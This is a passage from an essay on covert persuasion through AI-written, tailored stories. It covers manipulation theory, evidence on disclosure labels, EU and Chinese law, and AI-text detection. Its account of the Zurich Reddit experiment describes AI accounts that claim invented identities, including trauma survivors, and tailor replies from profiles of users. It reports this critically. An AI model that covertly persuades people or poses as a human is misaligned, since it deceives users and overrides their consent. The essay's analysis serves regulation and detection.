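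One way to distinguish legitimate storytelling from covert persuasion is to check whether other people can see the text and respond to it. They can with a broadcast drama, but not with a story that only one nurse has read.

### Four versions of the nurse's story

Four versions of Ruth's story show how the questions work. In the openly sponsored version, every customer gets the same story, with a notice at the top giving the insurer's name and purpose. In the version with consent, the notice stays, and the nurse has agreed to let the insurer use what she said about her father. The other two versions each change one thing in the version with consent. One removes the notice. The other has the colleague's carer arrive on Monday, although the real insurer usually takes four months.

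| Question | Openly sponsored, generic | Tailored with consent | Tailored, hidden sponsor | Tailored, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose open? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source open? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claims true? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data use agreed? | No data used | Yes | Only for personalised fiction | Yes |
| Exploits a weakness? | Perhaps a common fear | Perhaps her own fear | Perhaps her own fear | Perhaps her own fear |
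| Others can answer? | Yes | Only if she shares it | Only if she shares it | Only if she shares it |

Without the notice, the nurse also can't agree to let an insurer use information about her father's falls, because she doesn't know that an insurer is involved. Even with her full consent, tailoring has the drawback of taking the text out of public view. An operator could reduce this problem by publishing an archive of the stories with personal details removed.

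The theories disagree most about the openly sponsored version. Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, since nothing is hidden. For Klenk, it could well be manipulation if the insurer tested 20 drafts and kept the one that sold the most policies, without caring what readers learned from it. For Noggle, it depends on whether the story made people more afraid than the risk justifies.

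They also disagree about the hidden sponsor. This version closely fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. But if the insurer chose the plot because it gives an honest picture of waiting lists and shows how a policy helps, Klenk's definition would not apply, despite the secrecy. Many people would still object because of the story's source and its use of data: the nurse had no chance to take the insurer's interest into account, and she never agreed to let the insurer use her family's troubles.

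The definitions agree most on the version with false facts. It is trickery because it gives the nurse a false belief, and it is hidden influence because Susser and colleagues count deception as a way to influence someone covertly. The false waiting time is surely likely to damage her decision, so the story also meets El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. And an insurer that invents a waiting time is hardly trying to show the nurse real reasons. Only the strict idea of bypassing reason excludes this version, since she may reason well from the false claim, and that is a good argument against using the strict idea as a test for stories.

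### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. This experiment in covert persuasion raised most of these questions at once. The comments were arguments rather than stories with plots, but many were written in the voices of invented people.

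For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies. A language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. In one condition, other models first read the user's posting history and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, so that the system could tailor its reply. The researchers instructed at least some of the AI agents not to prioritise ethical considerations.

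*How Far Did They Go?* analyses the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that the forum's moderators later released. In 657 of them (42.9 per cent), the AI claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession, an ethnic background or an experience of trauma. In 707 (46.1 per cent), it referred to an identity of the person it was answering. It did at least one of these in 67.2 per cent of the comments.

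A language model assigned these labels, and the analysts checked 100 of the identity labels by hand without finding systematic errors. The 46.1 per cent figure for references to the other person still looks too high, because one comment in that category merely mentions teenagers and another mentions American tourists. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the AI used traits it had inferred about a user. The released data don't show which comments came from the tailored condition, so nobody can calculate that from them.

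The figure for claimed identities matters more, because a language model has no profession and has suffered no trauma. The AI also appealed to personal experience in 64.7 per cent of comments. A reader of fiction knows the narrator is invented, but forum users had good reason to think that someone describing a trauma had lived through it.

In their message to the moderators, the researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

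Moderators and users objected to the lack of consent, the false identities and the profiling. Some also doubted the study's scientific value, because the researchers couldn't be sure they were persuading people rather than bots. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken offline.

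The researchers' strongest point is that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI. That explains why they hid the source, but not why the AI needed to pose as a trauma survivor or why they profiled users without asking. Checking each comment for harmful content wouldn't have solved the problem, because a false identity can be objectionable even in a polite comment. Researchers can test hidden persuasion on people who have joined a study, as in the eight-week chatbot experiment, though participants may not behave quite like users of a public forum.

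The case differs from the insurer's scheme in two ways. Users of r/ChangeMyView had asked people to change their minds, so the persuasive purpose was largely open, and anyone could read the comments and reply to them. Even so, the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended.

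## What labels and warnings do, and what the law requires

A notice at the top of Ruth's story would be an easy way to address much of what is wrong with the insurer's scheme, but it would need to disclose more than the use of AI. If the nurse learns only that a language model wrote the story, she still doesn't know that an insurer paid for it. Recent AI laws focus on authorship, while most of the ethical objections concern the hidden sponsor and the use of her data.

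| Notice | Possible wording | What it should do to the nurse's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | "AI wrote this story" | Lower her expectations, so that she is less absorbed and objects more |
| Intent disclosure | "An insurer paid for this story to promote care insurance" | Prompt her to look for the sales pitch and allow for it |
| Targeting notice | "We used what you told us about your father" | Make her ask why the plot feels so close to home |
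| Accuracy warning | "The waiting times in this story are wrong" | Lead her to reject particular claims |

Evidence about one of these notices doesn't apply to the others. For example, if the nurse knows that AI wrote the story, she may expect clumsy writing but has no particular reason to doubt a waiting time it mentions.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the story

*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) reports two experiments on authorship labels. People had written all the stories, so any difference came from what readers believed about the author. In the first experiment, 325 people in a German sample read a story about either a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Beforehand, some read a short introduction to AI that writes stories, and the others read about a human author. Absorption in the story averaged 4.35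 on a seven-point scale after the AI introduction and 4.91 after the human one, a difference of 0.45 SD.

The second experiment, with 489 Americans, added science fiction. Two of the texts described ordinary life, such as a woman bringing her husband to a heated family dinner, and two described a future with intelligent robots. The AI label again reduced absorption in the stories about ordinary life, but the drop for science fiction was not statistically reliable. The paper reports drops of 0.45 SD for ordinary life and 0.17 SD for science fiction, apparently calculated as if the whole sample had read each genre. If half the participants read each one, the drops are about 0.63 and 0.24 SD, which fits the 0.44 SD reported for all the stories together. The label may well reduce absorption in science fiction too, though by less.

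Messingschlager and Appel think readers doubt that a machine can write about experiences it has never had, but accept that it has some authority on robots. Ruth's story, with its hospital ward and frail father, belongs to the genre where the label has the largest negative effect. The effect was about the same regardless of readers' general attitudes toward AI.

These results apply to people who noticed the label. The analysis of the first experiment excluded 71 of the 423 people recruited because they could not correctly recall the supposed author, although they had read a paragraph about the author just before the story. In the second, anyone who got the author wrong had to see the information again before going on. The AI introduction was also longer than the human one and explained that such systems use algorithms and the structures of existing works, which may put readers off more than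 a plain "written by AI" label would. The paper dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so readers may expect more of AI now.

Neither experiment measured beliefs, but a rough calculation suggests the loss of persuasion could be small. If Ratcliff and Sun's weak correlation between engagement and resistance (-0.131) were causal, 0.45 SD less absorption would produce only about 0.06 SD more resistance. However, Chu and Liu found that an AI label also moved readers' beliefs away from the story, so the label may work in other ways, perhaps by reducing trust in the author.

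Labelling plain arguments as AI-generated seems to have very little effect on how persuasive they are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

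| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | -1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | -1.04 | -2.89 to 0.80 |

The first interval makes it unlikely that the AI label removed more than about 18 per cent of the persuasive effect. The second is consistent with a loss of up to 30 per cent, which matters if the text would otherwise be passed off as a person's work. About 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants were the exception, as the message persuaded them about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

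Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions, and describing the AI as an expert may have raised trust in it. Their result might not extend to Ruth's story because their messages relied on evidence and logic, which they suggest people may accept from any source. They would expect a label to weaken AI messages more if the messages were personal, sounded human or targeted particular groups. So the evidence that a label makes a story less persuasive comes mainly from Chu and Liu's experiments, while the evidence that it reduces absorption comes from two research groups.

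A label may matter more when the story is presented as testimony. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted, such as an apology, as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If a reader of Quan and colleagues' health stories learned that no older adult had posted them, she would no longer have evidence that anyone had kept up the walking habit. A label would matter less to the nurse, because she never thought Ruth was real.

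### Finding out afterwards

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how people reacted when they learned about AI authorship only after reading. Their system turned comments about a plan to redraw school zones into first-person stories, each combining several people's experiences. In an online experiment, 198 American parents read either four such stories or lightly edited real comments. They rated what they had read, then said whether they suspected AI, and finally learned the truth.

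When the researchers told participants the truth about the stories, many didn't mind, because the stories still felt typical or real to them. Others found the stories less credible but still useful. Several were upset, and some felt scammed. The researchers told everyone, and only after recording their opinions, so this did not test the label or show whether learning the truth would have undone a change of mind.

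The reason for using AI seemed to affect how people reacted to learning about it. In separate interviews, 21 members of the school district's community were mostly accepting once they heard how many comments there were to process and that people had reviewed the stories. The nurse would learn that AI had helped an insurer reach its sales target, which is a weaker justification.

### Telling readers that someone wants to persuade them

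Researchers usually explain intent disclosure with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When they recognise a tactic, its meaning changes. Once the nurse realises that an insurer wanted the colleague's prompt carer in the story, that plot event becomes a sales claim. The model predicts that people then respond in whatever way suits their own goals, which doesn't always mean resisting. A nurse who has been meaning to compare policies might be glad to hear from an insurer.

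Fiction gives readers few signs that they are being persuaded, and a notice can make up for that. But readers also need attention to recognise a tactic, and the plot may take up most of it. The nurse could read the sponsor's name, accept it and no longer be thinking about it when the father breaks his hip.

Most of the evidence concerns other kinds of message. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled studies of forewarning, in which people are told that a persuasive message is coming. Forewarned people generally resisted the message more once they had received it. In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled studies of sponsorship disclosure, in which people learn that a company has paid for what they are reading or watching. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise the advertising and resist it, and it lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. Sponsored posts, articles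 and programmes are closer to Ruth's story than openly political messages are, but few are as absorbing as a good story can be.

The evidence on stories is mixed. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's drama viewers tended to show more reactance when they noticed the intent to persuade, but in the research that Green and Appel review, stories kept their advantage even when people noticed it. Persuasion can still work when it is open, since the open conversation in the eight-week chatbot experiment had by far the larger effect. None of these studies randomly assigned readers to see the same story with or without a sponsor's name. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much the insurer gains by hiding its sponsorship.

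The timing of the notice matters too. Sophie Boerman and colleagues tested this with sponsored television content in 2014. A disclosure before or during the sponsored part led viewers to recognise the advertising and think more critically about it, but a disclosure at the end did not. A notice at the end of Ruth's story would come after the nurse had taken in the waiting list and the colleague's good luck, so she would have to go back over the plot and work out which parts to discount.

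People may not see the notice. In Overney and colleagues' field trial, readers could check each story against the original comments through citations. Many of the people interviewed valued the citations, but visitors used them in only 194 of 1,675 sessions. An operator that puts the insurer's name behind an information button should expect something similar. If taking in a notice halves a story's effect on a reader, and 12 per cent of readers take it in, the average effect falls by only 6 per cent. If 80 per cent take it in, the average effect falls by 40 per cent. The halving is an assumption, but the example shows that a prominent notice can reduce the average effect far more than a well-worded one.

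### Telling readers which data shaped the story

None of the story experiments tested a targeting notice by telling only some readers about the tailoring. The best available evidence comes from two studies in which everyone could work it out, because they had just typed in the details themselves. In one, parents got letters from their future child, which had no detectable effect on their opinions. In the other, people used the As-If Machine, and its satellite story did affect their opinions. Knowing that their details were used evidently doesn't always protect people, though neither study shows what would have happened if they hadn't known.

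Where the data came from may matter more than whether the story is tailored. A parent who fills in a form expects to see the answers again. The nurse told the app about her father some time ago and for another purpose, so a notice could shock her. Reading that the story is based on her own situation could also make her more inclined to think its advice suits her. A useful notice would therefore have to identify who chose the message as well as which data went into it.

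### Warning readers about false claims

A general warning that a story contains errors does little to stop readers from relying on them later. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested such a warning in 2006 with stories that contained false statements about the world. Warned students used the errors in a later knowledge test about as much as unwarned ones. Easier stories did not help, though they should have left students more attention for checking. Students relied on the errors less, but still to some extent, when they had to press a key each time they spotted one while reading.

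This suggests that people can check fiction for errors but don't unless something keeps reminding them to. An app could mark each doubtful claim, but this would spoil the story, and an operator who knew which claims were false could correct them instead.

The word "fiction" is a weaker notice than a warning of errors, because it means only that the author didn't promise the truth. "Fake" means that the author promised the truth and broke that promise. In 2012, Appel and Malečkar compared texts presented as fact, fiction or fake, and Messingschlager and Appel cite their work as evidence that such labels can affect how absorbed readers become. But Green and Brock found no difference between the labels "fact" and "fiction". A warning after the story may also come too late, if Green and Donahue are right about readers who learn they were deceived.

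### What notices cost honest storytellers

An authorship label applies to helpful stories as well as manipulative ones. A health service that sends patients honest AI-written stories about exercise should expect the same loss of absorption as the insurer. If the insurer could avoid the label and the health service could not, the rule would put the honest stories at a disadvantage.

Readers already suspect AI authorship when there is no label. In Overney and colleagues' experiment, 28 per cent of parents who had read only lightly edited comments by real people thought AI had written them, compared with 48 per cent of those who read AI stories mixing experiences with opinions. Among Gallegos and colleagues' participants who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Reliable labels could help human authors by clearing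 their work of this suspicion. If labels are unreliable, readers might assume that a person wrote every unlabelled story, including Ruth's.

Intent disclosure is fairer in this respect because a novelist with no sponsor has nothing to disclose, so the burden falls on people who were paid to persuade.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, sets out the conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

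1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The hidden sponsor and the false waiting time both look like deceptive techniques. The Act's third condition is that the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. A friendlier view of insurance is not enough. The condition is hard to establish for one nurse, who might have bought a policy anyway. An app company that had withheld the story from some readers could establish it for readers as a group by comparing sales with and without the story.

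According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when a company does not intend to manipulate anyone. Software that tried many stories and kept whichever sold the most policies could therefore fall under it, although the insurer's lawyers could dispute this by pointing to the word "purposefully" in the ban.

Significant harm is the hardest requirement to meet. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, describes it as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The nurse has probably not suffered significant harm if she pays a modest premium for a sound policy that she can cancel, but she may have if she spends her savings on cover that never pays out. The Act also counts harm to a group, so an insurer that sold a useless policy to thousands of readers would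 be more likely to break the law than one that sold it to a few. Under the same recital, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same threshold of significant harm, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The nurse's worry about her father is the kind of weakness that Susser and colleagues have in mind, but she is 47 and has a job, and the worry isn't obviously on the Act's list. Her 80-year-old father would fit the list better if the app sent the story to him, because of his age.

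Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not suspend the existing prohibitions.

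### Which AI notices the nurse would get

Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A "provider" is roughly a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and a "deployer" is one that uses a system in its work. The company behind the reading app could be both.

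| Duty under Article 50 | Who has it | Does it cover Ruth's story? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Probably, if the app responds to what the nurse types |
| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it | Provider | Yes |
| Label deep fakes | Deployer | No, but perhaps its pictures or narration |
| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | No |

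The last duty applies only to published text, which the Commission takes to mean text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can access. How families pay for care is certainly a matter of public interest, but the duty doesn't cover the nurse's story because only she can read it. The Commission gives the example of a news summary, which needs no label if a chatbot shows it only to the user who asked for it.

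The text must also aim to inform the public, and the Commission lists "AI-generated fantasy novels" among texts that don't have that aim. Advertising copy is also exempt, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Even if Ruth's story qualified, the company could avoid the label by having a person properly review the text, including its facts, and by taking editorial responsibility for it. That exception is more practical for a newspaper than for an app with a million different stories.

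Tailoring therefore makes the labelling duty less likely to apply. If the insurer sent the same story to every subscriber, the story would count as published, and a regulator could argue that it informed readers about care. That argument fails if each reader gets a separate story, because none of the stories would count as published.

The Act's lighter disclosure rule for art covers only deep fakes, which are realistic AI images, audio or video that could pass for genuine recordings of existing people, places or events. When a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The rule doesn't apply to a written story, but it could matter if the app added a realistic film of the nurse's own street or imitated her father's voice. The insurer might then struggle to claim the lighter treatment,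 because the Commission excludes content whose nature may be unclear to the audience, and an advert disguised as fiction seems a good example.

The duty to disclose that a system is AI depends on whether the system interacts with the nurse. The Commission counts a single request and reply as interaction, but not the collection of one-time feedback alone. An app that sends her a story every evening and ignores her comments may therefore fall outside the duty. If the app writes tomorrow's story in response to what she typed tonight, the provider probably must make sure she knows she is dealing with AI by the time she first uses the app, unless that is already obvious. This would amount to an authorship label for the app as a whole, though not necessarily for every story.

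The Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying for someone. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This could require the app to name the insurer if it also arranged the insurance in a chat with the nurse, but probably not if it only provided the story.

### Marks that only software can read

The marking duty clearly applies, with no exception for fiction or private texts. Providers must ensure that AI-generated text carries a mark that software can recognise and that people have a way to check for it. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has now passed. How well such marks survive editing or copying is a separate question.

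A machine-readable mark warns only people who check for it. As the Commission interprets the law, the provider has to give the nurse a clear result when she decides to check a text, not when she starts reading, so she would first have to wonder whether AI wrote the story. The Commission accepts that such a mark can't replace a visible one, since it doesn't let deployers rely on the mark when they have to label a deep fake.

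The standard is stricter for notices that people are supposed to see. These must be noticeable and easy to understand by the time someone first encounters the content, and a line in the terms of use or under layers of menus isn't enough. These requirements fit the evidence on timing and attention well. Unfortunately, the Act applies them to notices about AI, and Article 50 doesn't require a story to name its sponsor or reveal that its plot is meant to sell something.

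A parent who makes a bedtime story with an app like Storybook has no labelling duty, because the Act exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The company that supplies the app must still mark the output. The insurer might also have no labelling duty, because the Commission says that a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertising agency and has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI. If the insurer only paid for "some stories about care", the duties would fall on the app company. If it also approved the prompts, it would struggle to argue that it was not a deployer.

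Companies that break the Article 50 rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A story that has the required machine-readable mark could still be illegal manipulation under Article 5 or break other laws.

### Rules about sponsors and personal data

The insurer's biggest legal problem in Europe is probably ordinary consumer law. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions, whether or not anyone uses AI. A company misleads by omission if it doesn't make its commercial intent clear, the context doesn't reveal it, and the average consumer is likely to make a different decision about buying as a result. The nurse wouldn't have to suffer significant harm for the insurer to break this rule. The directive also prohibits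 the false waiting time, rather than requiring a label for it.

Consumer law may also require an authorship notice. The European Commission points out that a service's reliance on AI may be an essential characteristic that the company must disclose before a customer signs a contract. The nurse might therefore learn about the AI when she subscribes, months before she reads about Ruth.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a notice about targeted adverts, but the requirement may not apply to the app. Online platforms that show adverts must tell each user that the item is an advert, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, and the main factors that determined who would see it. That notice would be close to ideal for Ruth's story. However, the Act defines online platforms as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, and an app that writes a private story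 for one reader doesn't easily fit that definition.

Data protection law better fits the use of information about her father's falls. A company must tell people what it will use their data for and have a legal basis for that use, and anyone can object to a company using their data for direct marketing. Her father has rights too, since details of his falls may well count as health data, and he never signed up for the app.

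### China's visible labels

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a hidden mark in the file's metadata and, for many services, a visible label. Services that write text as a person would can put the visible label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. Fiction gets no general exemption, because the duty applies whether or not the text informs the public about a matter of public interest. Users can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then make them responsible for labelling it and must keep a record.

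A Chinese version of the reading app would therefore probably have to show the nurse that AI had written Ruth's story. If the label came at the beginning, the experiments suggest that she would be somewhat less absorbed and might believe the story a little less. But the measures also allow the label to come at the end, where it would not affect her reading. In either place, she would learn nothing about the insurer from it.

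## Whether tailored persuasive stories can be detected

Suppose a consumer group obtains the nurse's copy of Ruth's story and suspects covert persuasion. Software can already tell, with high accuracy, that a model wrote it. But the group also needs to know whether the story promotes a view on someone's behalf and whether the app tailored it to the nurse, because any one of these three things can be true without the others.

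| Story | Did AI write it? | Does it carry a hidden message? | Is it fitted to the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's story | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A comfort story the nurse asked for | Yes | No | Yes |
| A generic AI adventure story | Yes | No | No |
| A novelist's story, secretly paid for by the insurer and sent to everyone | No | Yes | No |

A perfect AI-text detector would flag the first three stories, though only Ruth's is covert persuasion, and it would not flag the novelist's. In an app where a model writes everything, it would flag every story, so the group would learn nothing new from it.

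### How software recognises AI writing

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and text written by a model tends to use probable words. Perplexity measures this predictability as a single number, which is lower for more predictable text. If each word had a 1 in 10 chance, the perplexity would be 10. The commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity together with burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies over the text.

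Other detectors are trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network a large collection of texts labelled as human or AI, and it learns which patterns separate them. The makers of Pangram, another commercial detector, also find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI and retrain it on them, a method called hard-negative mining.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors in mid-2026 on passages of about 500 words, roughly the length of a story in the nurse's app. The human fiction came from published authors and predated ChatGPT. Three recent models generated the AI fiction, either from a simple prompt or after being given five passages by an author to imitate.

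| Fiction passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| AI from a simple prompt, missed | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1 of 99 |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |

The detectors raised no false alarms in 165 passages, but their true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 2 per cent, and perhaps higher, because the passages came from only 33 authors. Imitation was also easiest to detect in fiction. In scientific writing, the detectors missed about a quarter of the imitations.

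General-purpose models now detect AI-written text as well as specialised detectors do. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written ones. In a test using 200 stories too new to have been in either model's training data, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified who had written the prose 98.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 96.5 per cent of the time.

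They separately tested whether models could tell who had come up with a story's ideas. This matters for Ruth's story because an insurer could have a model devise the plot and pay a person to write it up. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas in 98 per cent of 50 stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30 per cent. Fable 5.2 could also almost always name the company whose model had written a text, if that company was Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The consumer group could then identify the model's maker, but not the insurer who paid for the plot.

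### What weakens the detectors

Short texts give a detector less evidence, and editing can remove the patterns it relies on. Retraining a model is a more serious problem. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which further training on human style cut the detection rate for AI creative writing from 97 to 3 per cent. When Epoch AI only asked a model to imitate an author, detection of its fiction barely fell. An insurer that wanted to hide its use of AI would therefore have to do more than prompt the model well.

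Russell and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing that remain when the style changes. They took 10,272 short stories by human writers, had five models write stories from the same premises, and described every story by features such as flashbacks, subplots and how the ending is reached. A classifier using only these features scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Editing clichés and overblown prose out of 278 AI stories lowered its score only from 95.5 to 93.9. However, the stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, and a one-page tailored story has little room for subplots or flashbacks.

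The false-alarm rate depends on who wrote the text and where the user sets the threshold. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recalls a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of 91 essays by people writing in English as a second language. Current detectors do far better on most human text. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) proposes that users decide what error rate they can tolerate, then choose a detector that meets it. Of the four detectors it tested, only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5 per cent or less and still catch AI text reliably.

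*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that readers mostly spot AI text at about chance level, so they can't easily check a detector's verdict themselves.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's operator adds to text as the model writes it. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary randomly into "green" and "red" words at each step. It then makes green words slightly more likely, which readers don't notice. Anyone with the key can later count the green words to check for the watermark.

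If the two lists are the same size, about half the words in ordinary text would be green. Suppose that 140 of the 200 words in a passage are green. Chance would produce at least that many less than once in 100 million passages, so the watermark is almost certainly there. A shorter passage gives weaker evidence. If 14 of 20 words are green, the share is the same, but chance would produce at least that many about once in 17 passages. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words and only half of the new ones are green, the count falls to about 120, and chance would produce at least that many roughly once in 350 passages.

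A watermark can give much stronger evidence of AI authorship than a classifier can, but only if the operator added one and the person checking has access to the key or a checking service. European law now requires providers to mark AI text, but an insurer running an open model on its own computers could leave the mark out. A watermark in Ruth's story also wouldn't show whether the nurse had asked for comfort or the insurer had ordered an advert.

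### Story features that go with changed minds

Detecting persuasion is harder, and researchers have mostly studied what persuasive stories have in common instead. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) uses comments from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers later ran their AI accounts. The person who starts a discussion there awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

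Seven students read 620 posts and comments, judged whether each contained a story, and rated its narrative features from 1 to 5. Nabhani and colleagues trained models on these ratings and applied the models to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. They then estimated how each feature related to the odds of a delta, allowing for the other features, the comment's length and the people involved.

| Feature | Meaning | Change in the odds of a delta for each SD |
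|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Missing details about past events | +82% |
| Suspense | Hints of future events, with the outcome delayed | +16% |
| Event sequencing | Events arranged in time | +6% |
| Agency | Clear characters who drive the action | +3% |
| Surprise | Unexpected information that changes how the reader sees earlier events | -11% |

These percentages look large partly because only about 1.1 per cent of comments earned a delta. A comment that scored 1 SD higher for storytelling overall had 57 per cent better odds, which would raise its chance to about 1.8 per cent. The result for surprise is fragile, because it became positive when the researchers recorded only whether surprise was present. The features were not assigned at random, so people who tell good stories may have earned more deltas because they also make better arguments. Two earlier studies of the same forum found little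 connection between stories and deltas.

Even if the links are causal, ARGUS would not detect covert persuasion. Everyone who comments on r/ChangeMyView is supposed to be trying to change someone's mind, so the data can help distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, but not stories meant to persuade from innocent ones. People also want curiosity and suspense from ordinary fiction, so a detector based on these features would flag a good detective story and might miss a dull advert.

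### Why a message looks like a theme

*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying a story's purpose. Its system takes a story from social media, with a summary of the conversation and the community's norms, and writes out what readers would probably infer. These inferences cover ten kinds of response, including the author's overall goal, why the author told a story at all, the moral, and whether readers would agree with the opinion the story implies. A second model sorts the inferences into categories, one of which is persuasion.

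The researchers applied the system to 6,140 Reddit stories. When people rated its inferences in surveys, they judged at least 94 per cent of them plausible. But a plausible inference about what readers will think is not evidence of what the author wanted. If Ruth's story works as the insurer intends, most readers will take it for entertainment, and a system that accurately predicts readers' impressions should classify it the same way. The system's categories for morals are also very broad, such as "self-enhancement" and "openness to change", and none is as specific as "buy private care insurance".

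A stated moral isn't a reliable warning sign either, because models tend to add one unprompted. In Russell and colleagues' study, the narrator explained the theme in 77 per cent of AI stories and 52 per cent of human ones. The main character's choices settled the plot in 69 per cent of the AI stories and 46 per cent of the human ones. An ordinary AI story about a frail parent is therefore quite likely to end with a daughter making a wise decision and the narrator explaining it. Ruth's story, which never states its lesson, could look less preachy than an honest one.

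Analyzing a story's text alone cannot establish who requested it or why. A model could write the same words for a nurse who asked for comfort and for an insurer who ordered a sales pitch. Software can list the claims in a story, note that insurance solves the main character's problem, and pass the story to a person who can investigate the sponsor. It can also count how often insurance solves the problem across many stories, which is better evidence than any single plot.

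### Testing an app with invented readers

A consumer group can't tell from one copy whether a story is tailored. Ruth is a ward nurse with an ageing father, but many real women fit that description, and the app might have sent everybody the same story. To find out, the group would need to know what the app would have written for someone else.

It could get that information from an audit with made-up profiles:

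1. Write pairs of profiles that differ in one fact. Both might describe a 47-year-old nurse who works nights, with a father who has fallen twice in one and is in good health in the other.
2. Open an account for each profile and request many stories over the same days, because a model rarely writes the same story twice.
3. Have people who don't know which profile a story came from record the main problem in the plot and what solves it.
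4. Compare how often private insurance is the solution.

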